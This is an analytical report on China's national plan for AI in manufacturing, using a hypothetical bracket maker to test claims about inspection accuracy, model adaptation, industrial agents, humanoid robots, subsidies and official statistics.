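With the same camera, the share of flagged brackets that are good rises as defects become rarer. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a public dataset from a Bosch production line with about 1.2 million examples, of which 0.6% are anomalies. If 0.6% of the brackets were defective, five in six of those flagged would be good.

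A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show any of this. The first system in the table classifies about 97% of the brackets correctly, but passing every bracket without inspection would be correct about 99% of the time. Delong reports 90% accuracy for its strip inspection, which could mean that the system finds 90% of defects or that 90% of its alarms are real. Nanjing Steel is more informative about its crack-detection system, giving both 98.5% accuracy in identifying defects and a false-alarm rate below 2%. But if 1% of its parts were defective, a 2% false-alarm rate would still mean that about two-thirds of the flagged parts were good.

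Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making the system flag only the parts most likely to be defective, but it will then miss more defects. *Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring in power cable insulation* (2026) describes a system with thresholds that a factory can adjust to suit a process or a customer. If going from 3% to 0.5% false alarms raised the bracket maker's misses from two a day to ten, it would save about 256 rechecks a day and let eight more bad brackets through. That is worthwhile only if a bad bracket that reaches a customer costs less than about 32 rechecks, which might be true for a bracket that holds a cup holder but isn't for one that holds a seat belt.

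A second check avoids some of this trade-off. A slower program or a worker looks again at the flagged parts and releases the good ones. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reviews several systems that cut false alarms sharply in this way, but warns that filtering too hard can hide real defects. Inspectors also release defective parts when they get used to false alarms. If a tired inspector wrongly releases 5% of the 98 real defects, about five bad brackets escape each day in addition to the two the camera misses, for a total of about seven.

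### Why prompting and document retrieval come before training

A model that does well in the first tests will still need to be adapted to the plant. Article 17 gives the order in which to try the methods for doing this, from cheapest to most expensive.

**Prompting** means writing better instructions. The bracket maker might tell a general-purpose model to answer only in the company's standard fault-report format, and give it two good examples. This doesn't change the model itself, so an engineer can try ten versions in an afternoon and undo any of them. The ministries suggest that firms keep a library of prompts for both routine and unusual problems.

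**Retrieval** gives the model documents to work from. Software splits the firm's manuals and repair records into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a worker asks why press 4 is overheating, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and puts them in the prompt. The model answers from those passages and can name the manual page. If the manual changes, the firm replaces the file. CSET's translation calls this "retrieval-augmented fine-tuning", but the steps the article describes, linking databases and checking that sources are reliable, don't require training.

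**Fine-tuning** does change the model, by training it further on the firm's examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of its parameters. Parameter-efficient methods adjust or add only a few. One common method leaves a large table of parameters W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The firm needs much less memory for training and can keep a separate small add-on for each task.

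The order makes sense because the cheaper methods also show what is wrong. If the model answers well once it has the right manual page, it lacked information, and retrieval is enough. If it has the page and still can't write a usable inspection plan, it lacks a skill, and examples may teach it. Starting with fine-tuning makes it hard to tell the two problems apart. It also fixes today's facts in the model, so a change to the maintenance schedule could mean training it again. Retrieval typically fails by finding an old version of the manual, so staff should check the passages the software found as well as the final answer.

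The order suits language tasks best. For scheduling, article 16 recommends full fine-tuning on the production line's past data, and for diagnosing faults, training on sound recordings and sensor readings. For inspection, it recommends starting with a model already trained on images and fine-tuning it with a small number of labelled defects. The model needs these examples because manuals don't describe scratches well enough for a camera to find them. But with so few examples, it can easily learn the wrong thing. If all the photographs of scratched brackets come from the night shift, the model may learn to recognise the lighting instead of the scratches. An excellent score on old photographs followed by poor results in the first week on the line would suggest this kind of error.

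### Running a trial on the line

Article 18 calls for a trial in real production. The bracket maker could first let the camera system record its decisions while inspectors carry on as before. This stage takes the most labour, because the system and the inspectors do the same job, but a bad model can't do any harm. Next, inspectors could use the system's advice, and finally the system could reject brackets by itself. Going straight to the last stage would save a few months but put customers at risk.

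The firm also has to choose where to hold the trial. An easy line gives quick results and builds support among staff. Baotou Steel instead chose an old converter with the most complicated raw materials in the works, because ready-made systems often failed there. It says the model now gets both carbon and temperature right in more than 92% of batches, and it plans to extend the system to other lines. Some of its other claims are harder to accept, such as an 8% cut in carbon emissions per tonne of steel. Nearly all the carbon in the molten iron has to burn off with or without the software, and making the iron causes most of a steelworks' emissions. The figure might be right if it covers only the energy used at the converter, or if the plant now melts more scrap.

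A trial at a factory of the kitchen-appliance maker Silverline had mixed results. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that an automatic inspection station cut the time to check each cooker hood from 82 seconds to 61, well beyond the 10% target. But its defect detection was only about 85% accurate, and most of the errors were false alarms on white hoods, which would have been hard to predict from tests on hoods of another colour. Operators also looked at the product 82% less often. This lightened their visual workload, as the researchers note, but it also made them less likely to notice defects the camera missed.

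Staff may reject a system that works well technically, so Article 19 asks firms to design the screens and controls around the job. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports that quality workers at LEGO tried augmented-reality glasses, which show information over the wearer's view of the part, and chose ordinary computer displays instead. China's plan promotes such glasses for industrial inspection, so it would make sense for factories there to let workers try a few pairs before placing a large order. Showing inspectors why the system flagged a part can also help. In a controlled experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 checks for defects with AI advice. Those who also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area did better than those who saw only the AI's verdict.

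### Measuring the results and revising the model

Once the system is running, the ministries want a specialised team to regularly review its accuracy, speed, cost and stability, and how fully the firm uses its computing power. The team then has to find out whether the business is better off.

Missed defects are the hardest to measure because nobody noticed them. In the bracket example, the system passes 9,605 brackets a day, and two of them are defective. An inspector who rechecked 100 of these at random every day would find one defective bracket about every seven weeks. It is quicker to keep a box of brackets with known defects and send them down the line unannounced. If the system misses 2% of defects, a test with 200 of these brackets would produce about four misses. This gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate, but it takes just a day.

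The team also has to decide when to retrain the model. A model that never changes is easy to certify and explain to customers, but it may become less accurate as the factory changes. For example, if a new supplier's steel is slightly shinier, false alarms could double overnight. Frequent retraining helps the model adapt to such changes but can bring back old errors, so the team should test every new version on the same box of brackets. The team should also label some of the brackets that passed, because if it trains the model only on flagged brackets, the model can't learn from the defects it missed.

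To measure what the firm gained from AI, the team needs figures from before the project or from a similar line without AI. Many success stories that Chinese officials and companies publicise include neither.

### The steel-billet cutter on state television

In late November 2026, CCTV's evening news showed an AI system that weighs and cuts billets, the long bars of steel that rolling mills turn into other products. Engineers trained it on five years of production records and 2,000 pieces of advice from experienced workers. CCTV reported that the system cuts with an error of no more than 0.2% and has brought the company more than 200 million yuan in benefits.

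CCTV doesn't name the plant or say how much it produces, how large the earlier error was, or over what period the benefits built up.

- **The error.** CCTV calls it finer than a human hair. But 0.2% of a 12-metre billet is 24 millimetres, and 0.2% of a two-tonne billet is 4 kilograms. A hair is about 0.1 millimetres thick, which is 0.2% of 5 centimetres.
- **The comparison.** The report contrasts the system with old hands who judged the cut by watching flames and listening to the furnace. Steelworks already had better methods. *型钢钢轧耦合智能定重控制研究* (2024) describes equipment that weighs every billet on the line and automatically adjusts the length of the next cut. A fair test would compare the AI with that.
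- **The benefit.** CCTV attributes the 200 million yuan to cheaper ironmaking and lower fuel use. Ironmaking happens before there is a billet to cut, so at least part of the money probably comes from other systems.

As a rough estimate, a plant that makes 5 million tonnes of steel a year would save 25,000 tonnes if better cutting reduced its offcuts by 0.5% of output. Because the plant can remelt offcuts, each tonne avoided might save only around 1,000 yuan, or 25 million yuan a year in total. At that rate, saving 200 million yuan from cutting alone would take eight years. The cutter may well be a good machine, but outsiders can't tell unless the plant publishes its weight errors and steel losses from before and after the change.

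Such claims can vary widely even within one company. In June, Nanjing Daily reported that AI had raised Nanjing Steel's share of top-grade iron from 80% to 99%. In November, the head of the company's AI institute told Xinhua that the share had risen by ten percentage points. The two figures may refer to different furnaces or periods. The company also says that it has cut the cost of iron by 200 yuan a tonne, about 60 times the fuel saving that Baowu reports for its blast furnaces. Cheaper ore could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Nanjing Steel's best-supported claim is a small saving from AI coal blending of 5 to 10 yuan per tonne of coke, a range that includes Xinxing's 9.4 yuan.

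Companies may also use less AI than their publications suggest. TMTPost's *钢铁上市公司AI透视*, a review of listed steel companies, concluded that AI appears much more in the industry's reports than on its production lines.

### What researchers have found about returns

Studies that compare many firms show less favourable results in the first years, at least in the United States. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021, along with performance data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. It looks mainly at total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including labour, machines and materials. At first, productivity was lower in factories that used more AI, by 1.33% for an increase of one standard deviation in AI use.

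Struggling factories might be more likely to try AI, so the researchers also tried to separate the effect of AI from existing problems. They estimated a loss of about 44%, but this applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with AI skills. The researchers don't consider it typical of digitally advanced firms, which would have adopted AI anyway.

On average, firms that survived the early losses later grew faster than others. This dip followed by a rise is known as the "J-curve" of a new technology. Among younger factories, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with labour productivity growth about 2% higher between 2017 and 2021. The later gains exclude firms that failed, so they are somewhat higher than a manager could expect at the outset.

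Older factories had the worst losses, and about half of their loss was associated with giving up management practices that had worked well. Stocks of unfinished goods also rose in factories that used AI. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The bracket maker therefore has a reason to keep its daily production meetings and simple visual controls while it installs the cameras.

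Research on Chinese companies is more positive. *The sustainability payoff of AI* (Jian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied companies listed on mainland exchanges from 2011 to 2023 and found that heavier use of AI raised total factor productivity. It compares changes in productivity at firms that took up more AI with changes at other firms over the same years. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, which is doubtful if well-run companies both grow faster and adopt AI sooner. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Total Factor Productivity* (Xu and Han) examined how the effect differs with a company's characteristics, using data on 3,366 listed companies from 2015 to 2023.

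The American and Chinese results can both be right. Listed companies are mostly large and can spread the cost of a model over a lot of output, while the American data includes many small firms. The American researchers also found that when one factory in a company adopted AI, its sister factories became more productive, a gain that company-wide figures would include. This complicates the advice to compare a line that has AI with one that doesn't, because the line without AI may also be benefiting from it.

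All three studies mainly cover years before factories could use today's large models. These models need less preparation for office and design work, so the dip may now be shallower for those uses. It is less likely to have disappeared on the production line, where firms still have to connect old machines, label defects and retrain staff. A factory that started in 2026 could still be in the dip at the end of 2027, when the ministries count their benchmark enterprises.

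## Building industrial agents, robots and smart equipment

Measures 9 to 11 of the plan promote machine tools and robots with built-in AI, AI devices, and industrial agents. These products could take over some of the work that people still do after an inspection camera flags a bad bracket, such as finding the cause and adjusting the press. Only the agents have a numerical target, 1,000 by the end of 2027.

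### How an agent would handle a bad batch

Suppose the brackets from press 4 start coming out slightly too tall. An industrial agent might deal with it like this:

1. **Reading the data.** The software collects the latest bracket measurements, the press's force readings and the batch number of the steel. It summarises them for the language model.
2. **Planning.** A language model lists likely causes, such as a worn die or thicker steel, and decides which to check first.
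3. **Calling a tool.** The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to lower the press by 0.1 millimetres. An ordinary program checks that this is within the permitted range and sends it to the press's controller.
4. **Checking the result.** The agent compares the next 20 brackets with the drawing.
5. **Handing over.** If two adjustments don't help, the agent stops and sends the shift supervisor its readings and a record of what it tried.

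Checking matters because errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a ten-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time. If checks catch nine in ten errors and the agent can try again, the figure rises to about 98%.

Siemens's Eigen agent writes and tests the code that controls factory machines. According to Shanghai Securities News, the agent compiles its code, translating it into a form the machine can run, and corrects any errors this reveals. Compiling exposes a missing variable, but not a safety door that opens two seconds too early, so an engineer still has to test the program on a simulated machine.

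### Which parts of a factory can wait for an agent

In a July 2026 article on AI and the industrial internet, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides a factory into five layers. Lower layers can tolerate less delay and uncertainty. The table applies these layers to the bracket maker and gives typical times.

| Layer | Example | Time available | Possible role for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
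| Equipment | Stop the press when the force jumps | Milliseconds | Choose settings between jobs |
| Production line | Push a bad bracket off the belt | Up to a few seconds | Adjust the camera's thresholds |
| Workshop | Move an order to another press | Minutes | Make the change, within limits |
| Company | Plan next week's steel and shifts | Hours | Draft a plan for a manager |
| Supply chain | Agree a new delivery date | Hours to days | Prepare an offer for a person to approve |

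A language model often takes several seconds to answer, and an agent may need five or ten answers to finish a job. That is fast enough for the top three layers but far too slow for stopping a press, where the response also has to arrive on time every time. A cutting tool advancing at 10 metres a minute travels another 8 millimetres if the stop command comes 50 milliseconds late.

Mistakes are also easier to undo higher up. A planner can correct a bad schedule an hour later, but a wrong cut in a piece of metal can't be reversed. For the computers near the machines, Zhou recommends cut-outs so that one failed AI module doesn't stop the line.

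### Putting AI into machine tools

Measure 9 aims to put agents in the bottom layer, inside machine tools and industrial robots. To meet the time limits, the agent can choose the settings and leave the fast movements to a conventional controller. The measure also covers surgical robots, aircraft, ships, drones and self-driving cars, which are mostly things factories make rather than use.

A milling machine's feed rate, the speed at which the tool moves through the metal, is:

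feed rate = spindle speed × number of teeth × feed per tooth

A four-tooth cutting tool that turns 6,000 times a minute and advances 0.05 millimetres per tooth moves 1,200 millimetres a minute. Programmers choose cautious settings because castings vary in hardness and tools wear down. If the machine could detect a soft casting from the cutting force, it might raise the feed to 0.06 millimetres per tooth, which would shorten a ten-minute cut to 8 minutes and 20 seconds. An error in detection could break the tool and ruin the part.

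Machine builders have sold simpler versions of this adjustment for decades. AI could also learn from earlier parts and help write the program. Shanghai Securities News reports that such help makes machining complex parts faster and more precise, but gives no figures.

Zhou acknowledges that control systems are also one of China's weak points, along with high-end sensors and core industrial software. A Chinese agent attached to a foreign controller can change only the settings that the controller's maker has opened to outside software. China Daily reported that MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, promised in October to support intelligent control systems and machine tools that adjust their own cutting and inspect parts as they work.

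### What an agent may decide

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC and MIIT issued a separate set of opinions on agents across the economy. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The three bodies call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those an agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know what an agent does and to make the final decision.

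The bracket maker might let an agent reorder jobs on one press, require it to get permission before changing steel suppliers, and let only people decide whether to restart a press after an accident. But the opinions don't sort factory decisions into these groups or define who counts as the user in a factory, where the operator, the plant manager and the company may want different things.

The opinions encourage the use of agents for scheduling, adjusting processes and finding defects, and call for connecting them to machine tools, robots and automated lines. Regulators may require filing, testing and product recalls in "sensitive sectors and key industries", which could include a chemical plant or a steelworks. The passage on mandatory standards names healthcare, transport, media and public security, but not manufacturing, so for now most factories will have to set their own limits on what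 agents may do. Geopolitechs describes the general approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which is reasonable for agents that schedule production but much less so for those that control a furnace.

### Common protocols, identity codes and stores

The bracket maker's scheduling agent would be more useful if it could get delivery information from a steel supplier's agent. To connect each pair of 20 agents from different developers separately, engineers would have to build 190 connections. With a common protocol, they would only have to make 20 adaptations, one for each agent.

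Measure 11 calls for such protocols, and in June 2026 China published a seven-part national standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how it works. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it and issues credentials and a unique identity code. The agent's owner publishes a description of what it can do so that other agents can find it. Two agents must authenticate each other before they exchange anything. The last part of the standard covers how agents call outside tools, such as a database or a scheduling program.

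Two American protocols already do some of this. Anthropic introduced MCP to connect models to tools, and Google introduced A2A for communication between agents. MIIT argues that neither has won general agreement or fully meets the industry's needs. That may be true, but a Chinese standard could add yet another protocol, and a company like Siemens, which sells in China and the West, might have to support all of them. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible American and Chinese systems could split the market, though it also reports that Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association working on agent standards.

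The "Z" in the standard's number marks it as technical guidance, so companies don't have to follow it. At a meeting in Beijing in July, organisers handed out the first "identity code nodes", presumably parts of the system for allocating codes. Liu Xiangang of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said there that standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them were still to come, Xinhua reported. The bracket maker would want both standards before it let an agent order 20 tonnes of steel, because if the wrong steel arrived, the company would need to show who had agreed to what.

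The plan also supports app stores for agents. These should suit agents that do much the same job everywhere, such as checking contracts. An agent for a press is harder to sell this way because someone has to connect it to the plant's sensors and set its limits. MIIT's later "AI + software" plan promotes "agents as a service", according to the People's Daily article *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026). The supplier could then handle the connection and upkeep. The number of factories still paying after a year would be a better measure of either approach than the number of agents on offer.

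### Are there 100 agents, 1,000 or far more?

In November 2026, 34 leading factories reported more than 1,000 agents in total, against the 100 or so that officials had selected. That is an average of about 30 per factory. TCL's plant in Guangzhou reports almost 70 times that average and twice the national target. The plant is new, but the gap is so large that the companies are probably counting different things.

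Suppose the bracket maker installs one program that handles inspection, maintenance and scheduling. Inspection and maintenance run separately on each of ten presses, and scheduling runs once for the whole plant. The firm could report one agent (the program), three (the jobs) or 21 (the running copies).

Official definitions don't settle this. CAICT's definition, read literally, would cover a thermostat, since a thermostat senses, decides and acts. The May opinions add memory and interaction, which excludes the thermostat but doesn't resolve the question of copies. CCTV calls the steel-billet cutter an agent, although its report doesn't mention planning or use of other software.

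English translations of the target suggest that only new agents should count, not copies. CSET's translation says China is to "put out" 1,000 high-level agents, and a report on the Hunan provincial government's website uses "launching". On that reading, the number of agents officials have selected is the better measure of progress. They chose about nine a month in the first eleven months of 2026 and would need to choose about 69 a month from then on to reach 1,000 by the end of 2027. Because they could select that many in a single long list, the pace so far is a poor guide to whether China will meet the target.

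The label "high-level" would mean more if agents had to pass a test to earn it. DigiChina's *Lexicon* describes a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for evaluating how well agents perceive, plan, carry out tasks and work together. For factory agents, testers could add a trial at a plant the developers have never seen.

### What 300 million tokens a day suggests

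The 34 factories also use more than 300 million tokens a day, Shanghai Securities News reports. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. The daily total averages about 300,000 tokens for each of the 1,000 agents.

If the agent on press 4 calls its model five times to deal with a bad batch, and each call uses 4,000 tokens for readings, manual pages and the answer, the job takes 20,000 tokens. With 300,000 tokens a day, an agent could do 15 such jobs, or one every 96 minutes. That rate is plausible for finding faults or revising a schedule, but it isn't constant use. Cost is unlikely to limit its use, because at an assumed price of 5 yuan per million tokens, the agent would cost 1.50 yuan a day to run.

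National use had passed 500 trillion tokens a day by June, according to the People's Daily. That is about 360,000 per resident, slightly more than the average agent uses in some of China's most advanced factories. The comparison is rough, because the newspaper doesn't explain how the tokens were counted. Another official figure, which People's Daily Online reported in November, was only 140 trillion a day for March, which would mean that an agent uses as much as three people.

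The average number of tokens per agent could also be too high, because the newspaper reports the factories' tokens and agents separately and some of the tokens may have gone to office chatbots. But token counts leave out much of what industrial AI does. A camera model that inspects 10,000 brackets or a small model that forecasts the temperature of steel typically uses no tokens, so the 34 factories may use AI heavily even if they make little use of language models. The number of actions their agents completed each day, and the share that staff had to correct, would be much more informative.

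### AI phones and other devices

Measure 10 supports AI in phones, computers, tablets, home devices, headsets and brain-computer interfaces. China Daily reports that companies launched more than 20 AI phones and computers in the third quarter of 2026, and that flagship models can now carry out tasks on the device without constant instructions. More than 100 products, including televisions, glasses, car cockpits and earphones, meet level 3 ("assistant") of China's national grading system.

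This matters to manufacturing mainly because Chinese factories make these devices. Electronics makers' profits rose 109.9% in the first eight months of the year, though AI servers and data centres also contributed. The devices can also help inside factories. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up about 2 gigabytes. It fits on a tablet, so a maintenance worker could consult it in parts of the plant with no signal.

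Under a separate national goal, the State Council wants the adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027. This goal makes these devices easy to confuse with factory AI, but sales of AI phones could do a lot to meet it without changing how goods are manufactured.

### Humanoid robots

China had more than 140 makers of complete humanoid robots and over 400 models by July 2026, vice-minister Ke Jixin said, according to the STAR Market Daily. These figures do not include how many robots the companies have sold or how many of those work in factories.

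Companies have mostly shown humanoids doing simple handling work in factories. In 2025, for example, the Shenzhen company UBTech had dozens of them sort parts and carry boxes at Zeekr's car plant in Ningbo. Such demonstrations show that a robot can do a task, but a factory also needs it to keep doing so all day. A robot that picks up one part a minute and succeeds 99% of the time will fail about five times in an eight-hour shift, and if each failure stops the line, someone has to stay nearby.

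The plan calls for training grounds to improve this. At a typical site, people steer robots through a task many times while computers record the camera images and joint movements. A model then learns to produce similar movements. The weakness is that a training hall is tidier than a factory, where parts are oily, the light changes and people walk past. In July, Ke announced a campaign to train humanoids and other robots in real workplaces, which should help. Siemens has opened five of its factories in China to research on whether robots can transfer skills between production lines. If they can't, each new job will need its own training data, and a humanoid will lose much of its advantage over an ordinary robot arm.

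The advantage of humanoid robots is flexibility. Most factories were built for people, so a robot with a similar body could in principle switch jobs without changes to the building. For a single repeated job, a conveyor or fixed arm is usually faster and cheaper.

A rough calculation shows that a humanoid's reliability can matter as much as its speed. Suppose the robot costs 100,000 yuan a year, including upkeep, the same as a worker who does eight hours a day. If it works 20 hours a day, it breaks even at 40% of the worker's speed. If charging and repairs limit it to 12 hours, it has to reach 67%.

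Some people in the industry are doubtful about humanoids. Zhu Xingming is the chairman of Inovance, a large Chinese maker of industrial drives and controllers. At a conference in Nanjing in November, he ranked humanoids last among three routes for AI into the physical world, behind "super assistants" and smart machinery, Shanghai Securities News reported. He argued that smart machinery can combine AI with the known equations of a process, so it is less prone to invented answers and needs less data. Inovance sells parts for such machinery, which gives Zhu a commercial reason to prefer it. But his technical point is sound, because a humanoid has to learn thousands of movements, far more than the few known ones a press makes.

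Zhou Ji of the Chinese Academy of Engineering was more hopeful at the same conference. He listed large models for robots, along with agents and equations, among the technologies that the next generation of manufacturing should combine. The two views are compatible if humanoids take longer. The plan sets no number of humanoids for 2027, but it calls for "benchmark production lines for humanoid robots", in CSET's translation, which could mean lines that use the robots or lines that build them. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, so it could open lines that build humanoids well before the robots do much useful work on production lines.

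## Spreading AI across industries, regions and small firms

Most Chinese manufacturers that adopt AI will copy something that already works in another plant rather than develop their own agents or humanoid robots. Measures 4 to 8 of the plan are meant to encourage this. The ministries can't easily order private factories to change, so they rely on advice, demonstrations, official titles and money.

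### How the plan reaches a factory

The ministries start with sector guidance. In Appendix 1, they suggest uses of AI for five industry groups. The table gives one use for each group, and its last column illustrates how a firm might apply it.

| Industry group | A suggested use | What a firm might do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Identify and classify recyclable metal | Check scrap by camera before it enters the furnace |
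| Equipment manufacturing | Simulate a car body's drag while designers change its shape | Try dozens of shapes before paying for a wind-tunnel test |
| Consumer goods | Monitor the tension of yarn very precisely | Correct the loom before it weaves a flaw |
| Electronics | Rearrange production lines for small batches | Accept smaller orders, because switching products takes less time |
| Software and IT services | Simulate heavy traffic and network failures | Find faults in a program before customers do |

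The guidance gives a manager a shortlist but no prices or results, so the next step is to meet suppliers. MIIT runs an "In-Depth Tour", in which experts and AI companies visit industrial regions. A visit could let the bracket maker show its defects to several suppliers in one day. CCTV reported that by mid-October 2026 MIIT had held almost 30 of these events and matched more than 5,000 companies, or about 170 per event. Even if none of the 5,000 were suppliers, they would be about 1% of China's roughly half a million above-scale industrial firms. The number of matches is also a poor measure of how many companies bought anything.

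Pilot bases are for testing technology that works in a laboratory but is unproven in a plant. A supplier can run its system at a base for weeks under realistic conditions, and a manufacturer can see it fail without losing any production. China has more than 30 national AI pilot bases, according to CCTV's November report, and has just started building one for furniture and home appliances. The total includes bases for healthcare and transport, so fewer than 30 may serve factories.

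Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argues for such sites in his July article. He cites statistics that at least 80% of research results succeed commercially after pilot testing, compared with about 30% without it. Some of that gap must come from selection, since developers are more likely to pay for testing if a product already looks promising. But Zhou is convincing on the broader point that many Chinese industrial technologies are stuck at the proof-of-concept stage because nobody has tested them in continuous operation.

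Zhou was writing about opinions on the industrial internet that MIIT and seven other bodies had just issued. The opinions set out 18 tasks in six areas, including new pilot-testing centres, training for large and small industrial models, and common interfaces between those models. They matter for spreading AI because a factory can't copy a system that depends on a network it doesn't have. By November, China had 27,000 private industrial 5G networks and 1,260 "5G factories", according to the People's Daily Overseas Edition's *“5G+工业互联网”让制造业更高效* (2026).

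### Smart-factory tiers

The smart-factory scheme has four tiers, which give managers a title to work towards. *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (2025) sets out the criteria for each tier, and Shanghai Securities News reported in November 2026 how many factories each one had.

| Tier | Factories | Minimum maturity level, out of five | Results required | Minimum share of uses that involve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | More than 60,000 | 2 | Better than the provincial average for the industry | None |
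| Advanced | More than 13,000 | 2 | Among the best in the province | None |
| Excellent | More than 750 | 3 | Among the best in China | 20% |
| Leading | 49 | 4 | Best in the world | 60% |

A basic factory needs automated key processes, real-time data and management software, but it doesn't need AI. An advanced factory should have some "intelligent" applications, but the criteria set no minimum. The 60,000 basic and 13,000 advanced factories are therefore digital and could adopt AI more easily than others, but only factories in the top two tiers are certain to use it. The 49 leading factories are on a "cultivation list", which suggests that officials expect them to develop further.

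A factory with 20 recognised uses of smart manufacturing needs AI in four of them to be rated excellent and in 12 to be rated leading. The 34 newest leading factories report that more than 70% of their uses involve AI. A factory could also raise its share by listing fewer uses, since AI in four uses is 20% of 20 but 40% of ten.

The criteria put some pressure on firms to buy Chinese products. Key equipment, software and operating systems must be "secure and controllable" (安全可控), a phrase the document doesn't define. Appendix 2 of the plan leaves a firm free to choose a foreign product, but a manager who wants a title may decide that a domestic one is safer. The criteria therefore support SESEC's warning about localization better than the plan itself does.

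### Shanghai, Chongqing and other local plans

Shanghai's industry commission and two other city bodies issued *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025) in August 2025, more than four months before the eight central bodies finished the national plan. The Chinese text allows three years for the work, while the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils 'AI + Manufacturing' plan* (2025) gives a deadline of 2027. The two agree only if 2025 counts as the first year.

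| | Shanghai | Chongqing | Hebei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and factories | 3,000 firms with intelligent applications; about 10 demonstration factories | 40 "future factories"; 40 factories in the top two national tiers | No number among the main targets |
| Models and agents | 10 leading industry models | No number | 4 to 5 leading industrial models; 30 agents |
| Uses and products | 100 demonstration uses; 100 smart products | A group of typical uses | No number among the main targets |
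| Shared resources | About 5 full-service suppliers | 30 "industry brains" | 10 high-quality datasets |

Shanghai's target of 3,000 firms is the most useful of these because it concerns adoption, although a firm might count with only one small application. The city also promised a guide for each common use, which would teach a factory manager more than another list of demonstration projects. The guides are meant to cover which model to choose, what data to prepare, how long training takes and how much computing power the system needs.

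Chongqing's plan puts more weight on shared platforms. An "industry brain" pools data, models and software for one industry, and future factories connect to it. If it works, a small parts maker could use a model it couldn't afford to build. The risk is that the city builds 30 platforms but factories keep their data to themselves, as steelmakers in Hebei have tended to do.

Guizhou, a poorer province next to Chongqing, is moving more slowly. *贵州省智能工厂梯度培育方案*, a draft for public comment, aims to digitise all above-scale industrial firms by 2030 and to develop a group of excellent factories by 2035, whereas Chongqing wants its 40 top-tier factories by 2027. Guizhou's dates are probably more realistic for a province where many plants still have to connect their machines. The national targets don't require every region to catch up, and the 1,000 benchmark enterprises could all be on the coast.

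Local governments also tried out policies that the ministries later adopted nationally. In April 2025, Guangdong published a first list of AI uses in four sectors (*“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）*), and 10 of the 30 types of use were in manufacturing. One entry describes a model that links the materials in an electronic component to its performance and estimates the share of good parts. The national catalogue followed 18 months later.

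### Vouchers, state orders and the national fund

Vouchers reduce the price of a trial. Shanghai's 2025 plan introduced them for models, computing power and training data, with the city paying a proportion of the bill. The city's July 2026 measures set ceilings for several kinds of support:

- renting AI computing power to develop industrial models and agents: up to 40 million yuan
- using another company's model in an industrial application: up to 5 million yuan
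- buying high-quality training data: up to 5 million yuan
- building a pilot base, or turning a manufacturer into a model for others: up to 20 million yuan each

The subsidy ceilings are very high for a small manufacturer. If the city paid 30% of the rent, a firm would have to spend about 133 million yuan to get the full 40 million. At 100 yuan an hour per server, 133 million yuan would rent about 150 AI servers day and night for a year. AI companies and the largest manufacturers could use that much. The bracket maker would gain more from the trial token vouchers that Shanghai encourages cloud companies to offer, or from a discount on a finished product.

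Shanghai's maximum subsidy for renting computing power is eight times its maximum for using someone else's model. That makes sense if the city needs new industrial models, but it could also encourage companies to build a model when they could have bought one. The city excludes rent paid to a related company, so a group can't collect money for renting servers from itself.

The plan also calls for central state-owned firms to open their plants to large-scale uses of AI. A small supplier that sells an AI system to a state steelworks gains revenue, a place to improve the product and a customer it can cite when selling to other steelworks. But a system designed for a giant state company may be too expensive or complicated for other firms.

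The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan. It invests in firms, so most of its money should go to technology suppliers. Manufacturers benefit later, if those suppliers develop something worth buying. The fund equals about 5% of the core AI industry's annual output, which MIIT puts at 1.2 trillion yuan, and it will presumably spend the money over several years. Its influence therefore depends largely on whether private investors and banks follow it.

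To give smaller firms another source of money, Shanghai and Chongqing are exploring ways to let banks consider production data when they decide on loans. Records of presses running two full shifts a day could help a company that has orders but little property to offer as security. Firms may share such records selectively, since evidence of idle machines could hurt their chances of getting a loan.

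### The catalogue of 1,000 uses

MIIT released its catalogue of "high-value" AI uses at a conference in Jinan on 15 October 2026. CAICT led the work with other research institutes, under MIIT's science and technology department. According to Xue Dong's *人工智能赋能新型工业化高价值场景正式发布* (2026), the catalogue contains a map of uses for each of 20 industries and a file on each use. It covers just over 1,000 uses, or about 50 per industry.

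The 20 industries with maps don't quite match those in Appendix 1. Xue names 18 of them, including medical equipment, which has no entry of its own in the appendix. The 18 don't include new materials, shipbuilding, textiles or food, so at least two of these four have no map unless CAICT put them under another heading. The appendix's section on historically Chinese industries covers baijiu (a strong liquor), porcelain and tea, but the catalogue lists it as baijiu.

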